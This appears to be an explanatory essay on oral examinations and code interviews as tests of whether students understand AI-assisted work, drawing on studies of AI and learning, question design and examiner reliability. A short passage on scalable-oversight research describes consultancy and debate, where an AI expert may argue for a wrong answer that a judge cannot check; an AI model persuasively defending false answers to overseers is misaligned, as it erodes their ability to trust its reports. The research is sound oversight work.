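# Live questioning as a test of the understanding behind AI-assisted work

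## What is live questioning meant to find out?

Live questioning tests the person who submitted a piece of work by asking them about it, and each question can depend on the last answer. In universities, the usual form is the viva (short for *viva voce*, Latin for "by live voice"), an oral examination where students defend their essay or thesis. In a code interview, an instructor or colleague goes through a programmer's code with them, and employers do something similar with job candidates. AI safety researchers also question AI models, mostly when the model knows more than the person who must decide whether to believe it.

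For a long time, teachers could do much of the checking of students' understanding by reading the finished essay or program. A good essay was decent evidence that its author had thought about the subject, because few people could write one without thinking. Students could always copy or pay somebody, but that took some trouble, and a language model removes most of it. In *Making AI work for students* (2026), the Office for Students (England's higher-education regulator) and the sector body Advance HE concluded that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without demonstrating the knowledge being tested. They also found that AI detectors do not reliably identify such work. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, report that the regulator's latest guidance therefore recommends more secure, AI-free assessment,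 including vivas.

*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites surveys in which 88% of UK undergraduates in 2025, and 94% in 2026, said they used AI to help with their assessments. In *‘You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam’* (Gecker, 2026), American college teachers say that students now hand in perfect take-home work that they cannot explain.

### Good work, less understanding

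Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. Because the students started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare changes among those who had started with changes among those who had not. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. A teacher who saw only the homework would have thought these students were improving. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so something else that changed when they started could account for part of the fall in exam scores.

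Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, avoided that difficulty by randomly assigning who could use AI. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that run several jobs at once. Each participant had up to 35 minutes to write two pieces of code: a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half the participants could consult a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could produce a full correct solution to either task on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, worth 27 points, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the library.

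The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010), which is a large gap for so short an exposure. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to practice, since people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

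Every participant with AI finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time. Anyone who judged the two groups' understanding by their finished programs would have ranked the AI group higher, although it understood less.

People can use AI help and still understand their work. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Four people handed the whole job to the assistant and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also let the assistant write the code, but then asked it follow-up questions until they understood the code, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people who ask follow-up questions may differ in other ways from people who don't, so the results don't prove that asking caused the learning. But both groups submitted code that the assistant had generated, so an examiner who knew only where the code came from could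 not have told who was able to explain it.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that GPT-4o was already an old model when the study ran, and that half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping generated code by hand, which makes the study a poor guide to how much time AI saves. He agrees with the study that people who simply give the problem to the model learn a lot less. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, because people using an agent need to think less about what to ask. So the age of the model seems to me a weaker objection to the quiz result than to the timing result.

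In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had stricter warnings, about a quarter still did, and some of them also used it on the quiz. People can use AI on a written comprehension test they take unobserved, just as they can on the essay it is supposed to check. Shen and Tamkin solved this problem by switching to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens.

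Students were writing working programs they didn't fully understand before chatbots existed. For *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) studied an online introductory course in Finland in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Students submitted a program for automatic testing and then typed short answers to two or three questions about it. In one exercise, they wrote a function that joins the name of a musical note to its pitch number, so that "G" and 4 give "G4". They then had to say what the function's two parameters are called, where their values come from when the test page runs, and how returning a value differs from printing it.

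Of the 72 students whose programs passed every test, 27 got at least one of these questions wrong. In a later exercise, on loops that print a rocket countdown, 20 of 66 did. Almost everyone could name the parameters. Students made mistakes when they had to trace where a value came from or say what a line of code does. Those tasks are closer to what understanding means here, which is being able to say why the work is as it is and what would change if its conditions changed.

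Students who answered correctly also tended to do better in later chapters. Among those who passed the tests in the note exercise, students who answered correctly earned a median of 98% of the exercise points in the next four chapters, compared with 50% for those who answered wrongly. For the countdown exercise, the medians were 86% and 71%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

"A third could not explain their code" slightly overstates the result, since one bad answer was enough to put a student in that third. Many students were also writing in a second language. One of them, in an exercise on web pages, wrote that "event listeners are activated", which might mean that the program sets them up (right) or that it runs them (wrong), and Lehtinen and colleagues could not tell which. A live questioner could have asked the student. Neither they nor Shen and Tamkin used live questioning,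 so their results show that good work and poor understanding often go together, but not how well a conversation would detect poor understanding.

### Turing's viva

Turing (1950) contains a well-known statement of the idea that a conversation can detect whether someone understands a subject. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed judging machines by a game in which an interrogator tries to tell their answers from a person's. Turing wrote that examiners already made frequent use of the game, without the human competitor, under the name of viva voce, to discover whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

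Turing was replying to Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, who had said that a machine would equal a brain only when it could "not only write" a sonnet "but know that it had written it". Turing imagined putting a machine that had produced a sonnet through a viva. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well in the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The interrogator gets the machine to agree that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's genial old gentleman, is a reminder of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The machine objects that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

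Each question takes away the reason the witness has just given. The witness says that "spring" would not fit the metre, so the interrogator suggests "winter", which does. The witness then objects to what winter suggests, so the interrogator gives an example of a pleasant winter's day. Someone who had memorised the sonnet, or even a commentary on it, might manage the first question but would find the later ones increasingly difficult. Turing thought that sustained answers of this quality would rule out what Jefferson called an "easy contrivance", such as a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet. Because Turing invented the exchange, it is an argument about what a viva could establish, not evidence that real vivas do so.

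### Understanding, authorship and correctness

Turing's interrogator wants to know whether the witness understands the poem. A questioner may instead want to know who produced the work, or whether the work is right, and people who talk about "checking" AI-assisted work often don't distinguish these aims. Panos Ipeirotis of New York University told Gecker what he wanted to learn from his oral exam on a group project: "Do you know what your team did? Were you a free rider?" He also wanted to know whether the student had left everything to AI. His first question is about understanding and the other two are about authorship, and a student could do well on one and badly on the other.

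The two AI users who averaged 86% on the Trio quiz understood code they had not written. People can also fail to understand old programs they wrote themselves. Sarne and colleagues therefore score understanding and authorship separately, so that a nervous but genuine student is not mistaken for an impostor. In their course, a student who used AI and can explain every decision scores well. The University of Technology Sydney's *Coauthorship Integrity* describes a doctoral project there that starts from the same position. The project's question is "Are you sure you understand your own writing?", however much AI the student used.

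Whether the work is correct is also a separate question from whether the student understands it. A student can explain clearly why they chose a method that is wrong, or submit a correct proof that they cannot follow.

| Practice | Who answers | What the questioner mainly wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Viva | A student, about their own submission | Understanding, and often authorship |
| Code interview | A programmer, about their own program | Understanding, and authorship where the questioner has doubts |
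| Job interview | A candidate, sometimes about a take-home task | Understanding, as a sign of how they would do the job; authorship of the task |
| Consultancy | One expert, usually an AI model | Correctness |
| Debate | Two experts on opposite sides, usually AI models | Correctness |

Consultancy and debate come from research on scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise an AI system that knows more or can do more. In consultancy, a judge questions a single expert, who in experiments argues for a wrong answer half the time. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In both methods, nobody doubts who produced the answer, and the judge has no particular interest in whether the expert understands it.

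The examiner in a viva normally knows the subject and can check the work without the student's help, so a clear explanation is evidence of how well the student understands it. The judge in a consultancy questions the expert because they cannot check the answer themselves. This makes a clear explanation much harder to interpret, since an expert who understands the subject thoroughly may also be best able to defend a false answer.

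### Reliability, validity and base rate

Whatever the questioner is after, three ideas from testing help in judging how well they get it.

Reliability is how consistent a score would be with other questions, another examiner or another day, usually measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Finnish note exercise, at least 18 of the students with working programs could name their function's parameters but could not say where the values came from. If an examiner had time for only one of those two questions and picked it by tossing a coin, the toss would decide whether these students passed, and a second examiner who also tossed a coin would often reach a different result.

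Validity is how far a score reflects what the examiner set out to measure. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, argues that vivas that reward fluency instead of understanding will penalise students who stammer. Two examiners who both mark fluency might agree about such a student every time, which would make their scores highly reliable but not valid as a measure of what the student knows.

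The base rate is the share of the people or answers under test that have the fault the questioner is looking for. Suppose a viva fails 90% of students who do not understand their work and 10% of those who do. In a class of 200 where half do not understand, it fails 90 of them and 10 who do understand, so nine in ten fails are correct. If only 10 of the 200 do not understand, the same viva fails 9 of them and 19 who do, so about two thirds of the fails are mistakes. Examiners seldom know the base rate in their own class. The Finnish figure of roughly one in three is a rough guide at best. It comes from a single introductory course, taken before ChatGPT by students ranging from first-time programmers to people with years in the industry, and it counts anyone who got even one question wrong.

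## Which questions separate understanding from recall?

The imaginary viva above failed 90% of the students who did not understand their work. How close a real viva gets to that depends largely on what the examiner asks. Suppose a student's essay argues that a higher minimum wage did not reduce the number of jobs in a town, because employment there rose the following year. Asking "What is your argument?" only tests whether the student has read the essay. The examiner learns more by asking what the student would conclude if employment had risen twice as fast in the next town, where the minimum wage stayed the same. The essay doesn't contain the answer, and the student can only work it out if they know why the employment figure mattered.

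Students can find answers they don't understand in four places: the submission itself, the assignment brief, general theory, and a memorised explanation. A follow-up question works when none of these contains the answer. Sarne and colleagues followed much the same principle in designing the questions for an AI system that examined operating-systems students on their own code. Course staff rejected about 15% of the topics the system proposed, including those that students could have answered from the instructions alone. The system wrote each question during the exam, about specific lines of the student's program, so nobody could know the wording in advance.

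*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of question. Thirty-one researchers, mostly PhD students and postdocs, took a typed test on one of their own papers and another on a stranger's paper, which they had received the day before. Each test had eight questions, two of each kind, and lasted up to 15 minutes. A language model wrote the questions beforehand and marked the answers, without follow-ups. Participants could search the paper while answering.

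| Question | Mean score, own paper (out of 100) | Mean score, stranger's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the version of a fact that the paper reports (multiple choice) | 85 | 71 |
| Explain a concept that the paper uses but doesn't define | 42 | 18 |
| Justify a choice that the paper doesn't explain | 37 | 15 |
| Name a condition under which the method or finding would break down, and say why | 35 | 6 |

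Anyone could find the facts by searching. If you picked at random one test that someone took on their own paper and one that someone took on a stranger's paper, the first would have the higher score about 60% of the time on the factual questions alone, where chance would give 50%. On the other three kinds of question together, it would have the higher score 93% of the time.

These gaps probably overstate how well the questions test understanding, because 19 of the 31 participants had spent five minutes or less on the stranger's paper. Someone who hands in AI-written work has usually at least read it. Real authors also struggled, scoring zero on 40% of the breakdown questions about their own papers. Some of those zeros were due to the marking, since 16 participants disputed some part of it.

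### What each kind of question tests

"Why did you do it this way?" tests whether the student knows the alternatives. It only works if the submission doesn't already give the reason, so Payan and colleagues told their model to look for choices that the paper leaves unexplained, such as a cut-off or a statistical test chosen over an obvious alternative. One such question was why a study had shown its scenarios in a fixed order instead of shuffling them all, and what problems this caused for interpreting the results.

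Honest authors often have no good answer to this kind of question because they followed a convention. One participant told Payan and colleagues, "We just know we have to use this statistical stuff for our results", and scored 17.5 on the background questions about their own paper. This shows a gap in understanding, but it is no reason to doubt that the participant did the work.

"What happens if the input changes?" tests whether the student can predict how the work would turn out in other conditions. With a program, the examiner can often check the answer by making the change and running it. With an essay or a study, the student might give an answer that would fit any other. Payan and colleagues gave no marks for saying that the sample was small or that the results might not generalise, since people can write that without reading the paper. Expertise in the field still helps. One participant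 spent five minutes on a stranger's paper in their own research area and scored 76 on its breakdown questions, compared with 45 on the same kind of question about their own paper. Arguably, this person did understand the stranger's paper, in which case the question worked as a test of understanding but is weak evidence of authorship.

An examiner can ask a student to trace a line by following a value through the program and saying what each step does to it. This reveals students who misunderstand the program. A student in Sarne and colleagues' course could not explain a "break" statement, which ends a loop, and insisted that the loop kept running. But anyone fluent in the language can trace unfamiliar code, so a correct trace shows that the student can read the program but not that they know why it was designed that way. The equivalent question for a proof is how one line follows from the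 previous one.

A question about a flaw tests whether the student can judge the work as well as defend it. If the examiner in Sarne and colleagues' system finds a mistake in the code, it may drop its planned topic and ask the student to explain the mistake. A memorised account of what the code is supposed to do won't help much, because the code does something different. Payan and colleagues had their model use a gentler wording and ask about conditions "the work was not built for", since people who feel attacked tend to defend themselves instead of thinking about the question.

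Students can also memorize an explanation of every part without seeing how the parts fit together, so it helps to ask how two of them interact. In *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests*, Mikhelson (2026) proposes marking answers by how well they connect ideas, using a five-level scale from educational research called the SOLO taxonomy. Answers at the lowest level miss the point. Second-level answers give one relevant fact, third-level answers list several facts without connecting them, fourth-level answers connect them, and fifth-level answers apply the principle to a new subject. He rates the question's difficulty separately, so a student who answers a very searching question with a disconnected list doesn't get too much credit.

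Mikhelson also wants the examiner to help students who get stuck. The examiner first nudges them to rethink, then points to the missing idea, then narrows the question to the exact place where they went wrong, and finally just tells them the missing fact and carries on with the topic. The points for an answer are

P = γ × V,

where V depends on the difficulty of the question and the structure of the answer, and γ is a discount for hints. An instructor might set γ at 1 for no hints, 0.8 for one, and so on down to 0 once the examiner has supplied the fact. A student who has forgotten a formula but could use it perfectly well loses the points for recalling it and can still earn the rest. That seems a sensible way to keep memory and understanding apart, although Mikhelson argues for it from theory and not from a trial.

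A student who fully understands the work can still fail a badly worded question. In a study by Payan and colleagues, 21 of the 31 participants mentioned unclear wording and 23 were unsure how much detail to give. The researchers recommend asking about one thing at a time and telling people at the start how much detail to give.

### One exchange in full

Sarne and colleagues print one examination in full, chosen because its score was close to the median for the exercise. The student had written one C program that handles signals and another that schedules processes. A signal is a notice that interrupts a running program, and a handler is the function the program runs when the signal arrives. A program can also block signals temporarily, so that they wait.

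The first question was of medium difficulty. The student's handler was empty, and the program printed later, from a separate function that checked which signals were waiting. The examiner asked why the student hadn't printed from inside the handler. The student said they wanted to keep track of how many signals there were, and that printing from the handler would be ugly and hard to maintain. The examiner gave this answer 3 out of 5. The reasons were practical and came from the code, but the student had left out the main one, which is that C's standard printing function isn't safe to call from a handler. If a signal arrives while the program is partway through printing, a second call could corrupt the first.

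The score determines the difficulty of the next question. A score of 4 or more moves the student up a level, 2.5 or less moves them down, and anything in between keeps them at the same level. So the second question was again medium. It was about the scheduling program, which tries several methods of sharing the processor in turn and calls a reset function after each run. The examiner asked what the function clears and why. The student named three things: the processor time each process still needs, the time it has spent waiting, and its ID number, which the function sets to −1 so that the program doesn't try to reach a process that has ended. Without the reset, they said, the later methods might not run. The answer scored 4 because it named all three and explained what would go wrong.

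The third question was therefore a hard one. It asked how the student's program could always print its output in the right order when the operating-system standard doesn't guarantee the order in which several waiting signals arrive once a program unblocks them. The program checks for waiting signals while they are still blocked, and only then unblocks them. The student explained that the code looks for signals 1, 2 and 3 in that sequence, so their order of arrival doesn't matter, and added that the system records a signal only once however often it is sent. The examiner gave a 5 because the student had seen that the program's own checks, not signal delivery, determine the order. The average of 4, with at least one hard question, put the student in the 90 to 96 range, and the final oral score was 91.

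The student could have read part of the second answer off the screen, since the reset function lists what it clears, but the screen doesn't show what happens without the reset. The third question is the best of them because it describes a problem that the student's code solves but that is not stated anywhere in it.

The first question is a weaker test of understanding than it looks, because the reason the student missed is in the textbooks. Someone who had memorised "never print from a signal handler" could have given it without studying this program. That rule alone shouldn't earn full marks, since Sarne and colleagues reserve a 5 for answers that explain both what the code does and why, in terms specific to that code. Still, the student lost marks for missing a piece of general theory.

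The student also made two conflicting claims, first that their design let them keep track of how many signals there were, and later, correctly, that the system records repeated signals only once. A program that looks at the waiting signals can tell which kinds have arrived but can't count repeats. Turing's interrogator would have gone back and asked about this. Here, each answer's score helped set the difficulty of the next question, but the next question was about something else. A single hint of Mikhelson's sort, such as "What if a signal arrived while the program was printing?", would also have shown whether the student didn't know the missing reason or just hadn't thought to mention it. How well the system's scores hold up over a whole class is a separate question from how good these three questions were.

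### A script for human interviewers

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory programming course at Utah State University where 96 students could use AI as much as they liked. After each weekly assignment, they had to explain their program to a teaching assistant in a 15-minute interview, which counted for 70% of the assignment grade. The instructor trained the 11 assistants with mock interviews and gave them a script each week. The template for one programming task starts with half a minute of greetings, followed by three parts.

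| Part | Time | Questions | Marks | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem, with the code hidden | 1 minute | 1 | 0 to 2 | An accurate summary of the task and a realistic case where the program could fail |
| The solution in plain English, with the code hidden | 2 minutes | 2 | 0 to 3 | A complete walk-through, with reasons for the approach |
| The code, with the program running | 3 minutes | 3 | 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | A precise account of every part, including unusual inputs and what changes to the code would do |

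Hiding the code at the start keeps students from reading their answers off it. Students also hand in a written plan, and the assistant checks whether it is a real plan, a copy of the instructions, or a summary written after the program was finished. The assistant then asks how much the student used AI and whether it helped.

Some of the scripted questions are easy to prepare for. A student can answer "Give a brief summary of the problem you were asked to solve" from the assignment brief. The marking scale for the code is more demanding. To reach even the middle level, "adequate", a student should recognise at least one consequence of changing the code, and a student who can only describe the code falls below that. This works only if the assistant asks about a change, and the template leaves that to the questions the instructor writes for each assignment.

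Students in this course did about as well on two supervised multiple-choice exams as students in the previous two years, when the course did not allow AI. They pasted in 68% of the characters in their code, up from 61% the year before. Allowing AI doesn't seem to have done much harm, but the course had also replaced its lectures with videos and in-class exercises, so the interviews may not be the reason.

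Unpredictable questions can make a test less fair. One student complained about an assistant who "would go off script" and ask his own questions, and 31 of the 92 who answered a survey question about what they disliked said that some assistants marked more harshly or asked harder questions than others. Mikhelson thinks that people worry too much about asking everyone identical questions. Adaptive admissions tests such as the GMAT also give each candidate different ones, and only the standard for passing has to stay the same. But the publishers of such tests know how hard each question is because they have tried it on many people, and an assistant who makes up a question on the spot has no such information.

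### Is explaining more than restating?

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning, doubts that any of this tests understanding. He was responding to a proposal that students explain their AI-assisted work to an AI examiner, but his objection would apply equally to a human examiner. He asks what it means to explain or understand what you have written, "over and above being able to restate" it. If "explain it in your own words" just means saying the same thing differently, a student can pass by paraphrasing.

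Downes is right that many of the questions examiners ask call only for restatement. Examples are summarising the problem and naming a function's parameters, which nearly all of Lehtinen and colleagues' students could do. Sarne and colleagues allow for this in their scale, where an answer that says what the code does but not why gets only a 3.

The objection has much less force against questions about changes. When the student said that the later scheduling methods might not run without the reset, they weren't restating the program, because the program contains no version without the reset. They could also have been wrong, which anyone could have checked by deleting the line and running the program. Tracing falls in between, because the student translates what is on the page but has to apply the rules of the language to do so. When the question is about a flaw, restating the intended behaviour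 gives the wrong answer.

"Why" questions are easier to bluff, because a student who makes up a plausible reason on the spot can get the same marks as one who remembers the real reason. This matters if the examiner wants to know how the work came about, but less if they want to test understanding. Understanding requires the student to explain why the work makes sense, whatever they were thinking when they produced it.

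Students can memorise answers about changes too, as Downes could reply, perhaps by having a chatbot write fifty of them. But each answer covers only one change, and the examiner can choose another or combine two. One of Payan and colleagues' participants had an AI walk them through the stranger's paper beforehand and scored 1.3 out of 100 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper. That was one person with ten minutes' preparation, and longer coaching might work better. But it would be odd to say that a student who can deal with any change the examiner thinks of is only restating. If even that isn't understanding, the problem isn't specific to vivas, because no written exam can show understanding either.

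### Why students think they understand

Students who can only restate their work may sincerely believe they understand it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this kind of mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiment. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at first.

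The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

One explanation is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of somebody who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want to know which buttons to press, and an explanation of radio waves wouldn't help. A student who knows how to run their program and what it should print could easily confuse that with knowing how the code works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* makes a plausible prediction, though only a prediction,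 that the illusion will grow as AI makes answers easier to get, because people tend to count what they can look up as something they know.

An examiner therefore learns little by asking "Do you understand this part?", and probably least when the part is a mechanism. The experiments measured how people rated their own understanding, though, not how well examiners could tell who understood. Trying to explain something lowered people's confidence, which is a reason to have students explain their work before the viva as well as during it.

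Research on lying has tested the value of surprise more directly. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Aldert Vrij and colleagues separately interviewed members of pairs who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had done so and others had invented the lunch. The interviewer began with questions that liars would expect, then asked unexpected ones about the layout of the room and the order of events, and had each person draw the restaurant. Pairs of liars agreed less than pairs of truth-tellers, but only on the unexpected questions. Vrij and colleagues could use the level of agreement to classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers correctly, and the drawings worked best.

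This supports asking questions that students can't rehearse. But Vrij and colleagues were testing whether something had happened, which is closer to testing authorship than understanding, and they needed two people whose stories they could compare. The nearest equivalent in a university is a group project, where an examiner could ask each member separately how the parts fit together. But answers that don't match may only mean that the members divided up the work. Three of Payan and colleagues' participants couldn't answer questions about their own papers that a co-author could have answered, and one said, "I should go ask my co-author why he did it this way".

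## How consistent are human examiners?

The operating-systems student scored 91 after answering three questions. The score might have been different with three other questions or another examiner, and we can't tell from one transcript by how much. Most of the evidence on how much scores vary comes from medicine, where oral exams help decide who can practise as a specialist.

### Where differences in scores come from

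*The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* (Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues, 2024) analyses the "Hot Case", a bedside exam for trainee intensive care specialists in Australia and New Zealand. The candidate examines a patient for ten minutes, then spends ten more presenting the findings to two examiners and answering questions about tests and treatment. Each examiner gives a mark out of 10. The pass mark is 5, which means the examiner would be comfortable leaving the candidate in charge of the unit with minimal supervision. Every candidate takes two Hot Cases, with different patients and different pairs of examiners.

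In 296 attempts at the exam, the two examiners watching the same case gave very similar marks (a correlation of 0.91). Candidates' marks on their two cases were much less alike (0.30), so someone who did well with both examiners at the first bedside could easily struggle at the second.

To find out why, Hoffman and colleagues used generalisability theory, which splits the variance of the marks (how far they spread) into parts with different causes.

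| Source of the differences | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' overall ability | 0.65 | 25.0% |
| Cases | 1.65 | 63.4% |
| Harsh and lenient examiners | 0.09 | 3.5% |
| Everything else | 0.21 | 8.2% |

The exam is supposed to measure overall ability, so the other three parts count as error. The figure for cases combines two effects. Some patients are harder than others for every candidate, and candidates complain of a "lucky dip". Doctors may also know more about some conditions than others, so a case that is easy for one candidate can be hard for another, which is called case specificity. The researchers couldn't separate the two effects because the college hadn't consistently recorded which patient was which.

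Errors partly cancel out when an examiner's mark is only one of several. Averaging over two cases halves the variance due to cases, and averaging over four marks (two examiners at each case) divides the variance due to examiners and everything else by four. Reliability is the share of what remains that comes from ability:

0.65 / (0.65 + 1.65/2 + 0.09/4 + 0.21/4) = 0.42

Medical educators usually want a reliability of at least 0.80 for an exam with such serious consequences. At 0.42, the typical error in a candidate's average mark is about 0.95, which is larger than the typical difference between a candidate's ability and the average (0.81).

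Even if the examiners had made no marking errors, the reliability would have risen only to 0.44, because candidates would still have seen just two patients. The college would need 11 cases to reach 0.80. Splitting up the pairs of examiners would also help, since four examiners working in pairs on two cases give a reliability of 0.42, but the same four each examining a different case would give 0.57.

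Even a long exam on a single case can be unreliable. Hoffman and colleagues cite an exam for Australasian physicians in which one hour-long case, marked by two examiners, had a reliability of 0.38. Two long cases and four short ones together reached 0.71.

### Eight stations or twenty

The intensive care candidates also take a viva with eight stations, each with its own case. In 2026, the same team analysed 2,774 station scores from this viva. *The CICM second part viva reliability coefficient* (Bihari, Allen and colleagues, 2026), a reply to that study, gives its main results. The reliability was 0.61, and case specificity accounted for 51.5% of the variance, while differences between examiners accounted for 1.4%.

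The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliability changes with the number of stations. If one station has reliability r, then k stations together have reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With R = 0.61 and k = 8, the formula gives r of about 0.16, so a single station is a very poor test. Four stations would reach 0.44, and it would take about 20 to reach 0.80.

The formula assumes that each new station tests the same ability about as well as the others and adds its own independent error. A college that had to write 12 more stations might run out of good topics or test the same knowledge twice. Bihari and colleagues make this objection to the original study's projection for 20 stations, far more than the eight that candidates took.

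They also think the study used the wrong measure. If every candidate faces the same unusually hard station, their ranking may not change, but some will fall below the pass mark. A reliability measure for pass/fail decisions therefore has to count differences in station difficulty as error, while a measure for ranking can ignore them. Sabqat, Ain and Khan (2026), in *Validity and Reliability of SCOPE (Structured Comprehensive Oral Problem-based Examination)*, calculated both for a viva with 37 medical students in Pakistan, and got 0.79 for ranking and 0.70 for pass/fail decisions.

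According to Bihari and colleagues, the study makes the viva look worse than it is because it compares the 0.61, which is the stricter kind of figure, with a standard of 0.80 meant for ranking and with other exams' ranking figures, such as 0.71 for Australian general practitioners. They would prefer the college to report how many candidates would get the same result if they retook the exam.

About 35% of candidates fail. As a rough estimate, if scores follow a bell curve and the reliability really is 0.61, about 27% of candidates would get the opposite result from a second set of eight stations. At a reliability of 0.80, about 19% still would, so even an exam that meets the usual standard gets many borderline candidates wrong.

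The study also gave no confidence intervals, although estimates of this kind can have large sampling errors. It calculated that adding the two Hot Cases would raise the reliability to 0.64, but this treats a 20-minute bedside exam as just two more stations.

All six people who wrote the reply examine for this college, and one of them chairs the exam, so they have some interest in defending it. But they agree that the viva is imperfect and that more stations would help. One of their objections, that the examiners could talk to each other, implies that 0.61 is too high.

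### Harsh and lenient examiners

Examiners in the intensive care viva and the Hot Case scored candidates independently, but could discuss and change their scores before submitting them. Close agreement between two examiners may therefore mean only that one persuaded the other. Discussion also doesn't correct for differences between pairs. If a harsh pair sees a strong group of candidates, its scores can look like those an average pair would give an average group.

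Examiners call their harsh colleagues hawks and their lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, measured the difference in PACES, a British clinical exam for physicians in which examiners mark independently. They had marks from 1,259 examiners for 10,145 candidates, with two examiners watching each task. Differences in examiners' severity accounted for about 12% of the variance due to the separate effects of candidates, cases and examiners. By the same measure, Bihari and colleagues found only 3.5% in the intensive care viva. They think it more likely that discussion between examiners hid the difference than that the college's examiners are so much more alike.

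Hawks and doves made little difference to final results in PACES. A later study of the exam, *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, explains that each candidate met ten examiners, which limited the effect of any one hawk. A student who meets only one examiner doesn't have that protection. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* (Faherty, Counihan and colleagues, 2020) mentions a hawk identified in an older version of the British exam in 1974. In the group where this examiner was marking, 46% of candidates passed, compared with 66% of the rest.

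Faherty and colleagues also ran a small experiment in Ireland. Twelve doctors who examine medical students watched the same three videos, in which actors played a good, an average and a weak candidate. All twelve gave the good performance honours and failed the weak one. Four passed the average performance, six called it borderline and two failed it, and their marks for it spanned 24 percentage points.

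This is a problem for anyone using a viva to check AI-assisted work, because examiners find it hardest to agree on students who half understand their work, and those students' results matter most. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, likewise reports that examiners find it easier to pick out excellent candidates than to tell poor ones from average ones. It adds that even examiners who start with the same questions ask different follow-ups. The Irish doctors watched videos and couldn't ask follow-ups, so the experiment shows only how much their marking differed.

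### What makes scores more consistent

Adding cases improves reliability most, at least when an exam has very few. Hoffman and colleagues project that going from two Hot Cases to four would raise reliability from 0.42 to 0.59, while going from eight to ten would raise it only from 0.74 to 0.78. Sabqat and colleagues project that using six problems instead of two would raise their pass/fail figure from 0.70 to 0.79.

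Independent marking also helps, although it won't necessarily make the published figures look better. When the Irish doctors marked the videos again in pairs and agreed on one mark, the range for the average performance fell from 24 points to 12, and nobody failed it. But averaging the two marks each pair had given separately would have reduced the range to 17, and for the good performance averaging gave a narrower range than discussion (21 points against 24). Extroverted examiners tended to change their marks less, which suggests that some of the agreement came from personality, though with only 12 doctors this finding is tentative. A university with two examiners could still record both marks before they talk, to find out how often they disagree.

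Training and shared criteria are more disputed. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviews 102 studies from medicine and related fields and reports that agreement between examiners rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after training or standardisation. An earlier review, *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool*, cites a study in which a structured viva had a reliability of 0.80 and a conventional one 0.50. It also cites figures of 0.7 to 0.8 with a structured rating procedure and 0.3 to 0.4 without.

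Faherty and colleagues are more pessimistic. They cite one study in which training examiners had no significant effect and another in which it made them harsher, but inconsistently. They also quote a review that concluded that better rating forms and training had not produced meaningful improvements. The findings may conflict partly because examiners with no criteria have more to gain from a marking scheme than those who already have a reasonable one.

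Many studies also measure reliability in a way that can miss differences between examiners. The median of 0.75 in Torab-Miandoab and colleagues' review, which seems nearly high enough, was for Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a student scores on different parts of the same exam. If one harsh examiner marks every part, the marks can be very consistent and still be too low. Only 15 of the 102 studies reported how well examiners agreed, and about half had small samples.

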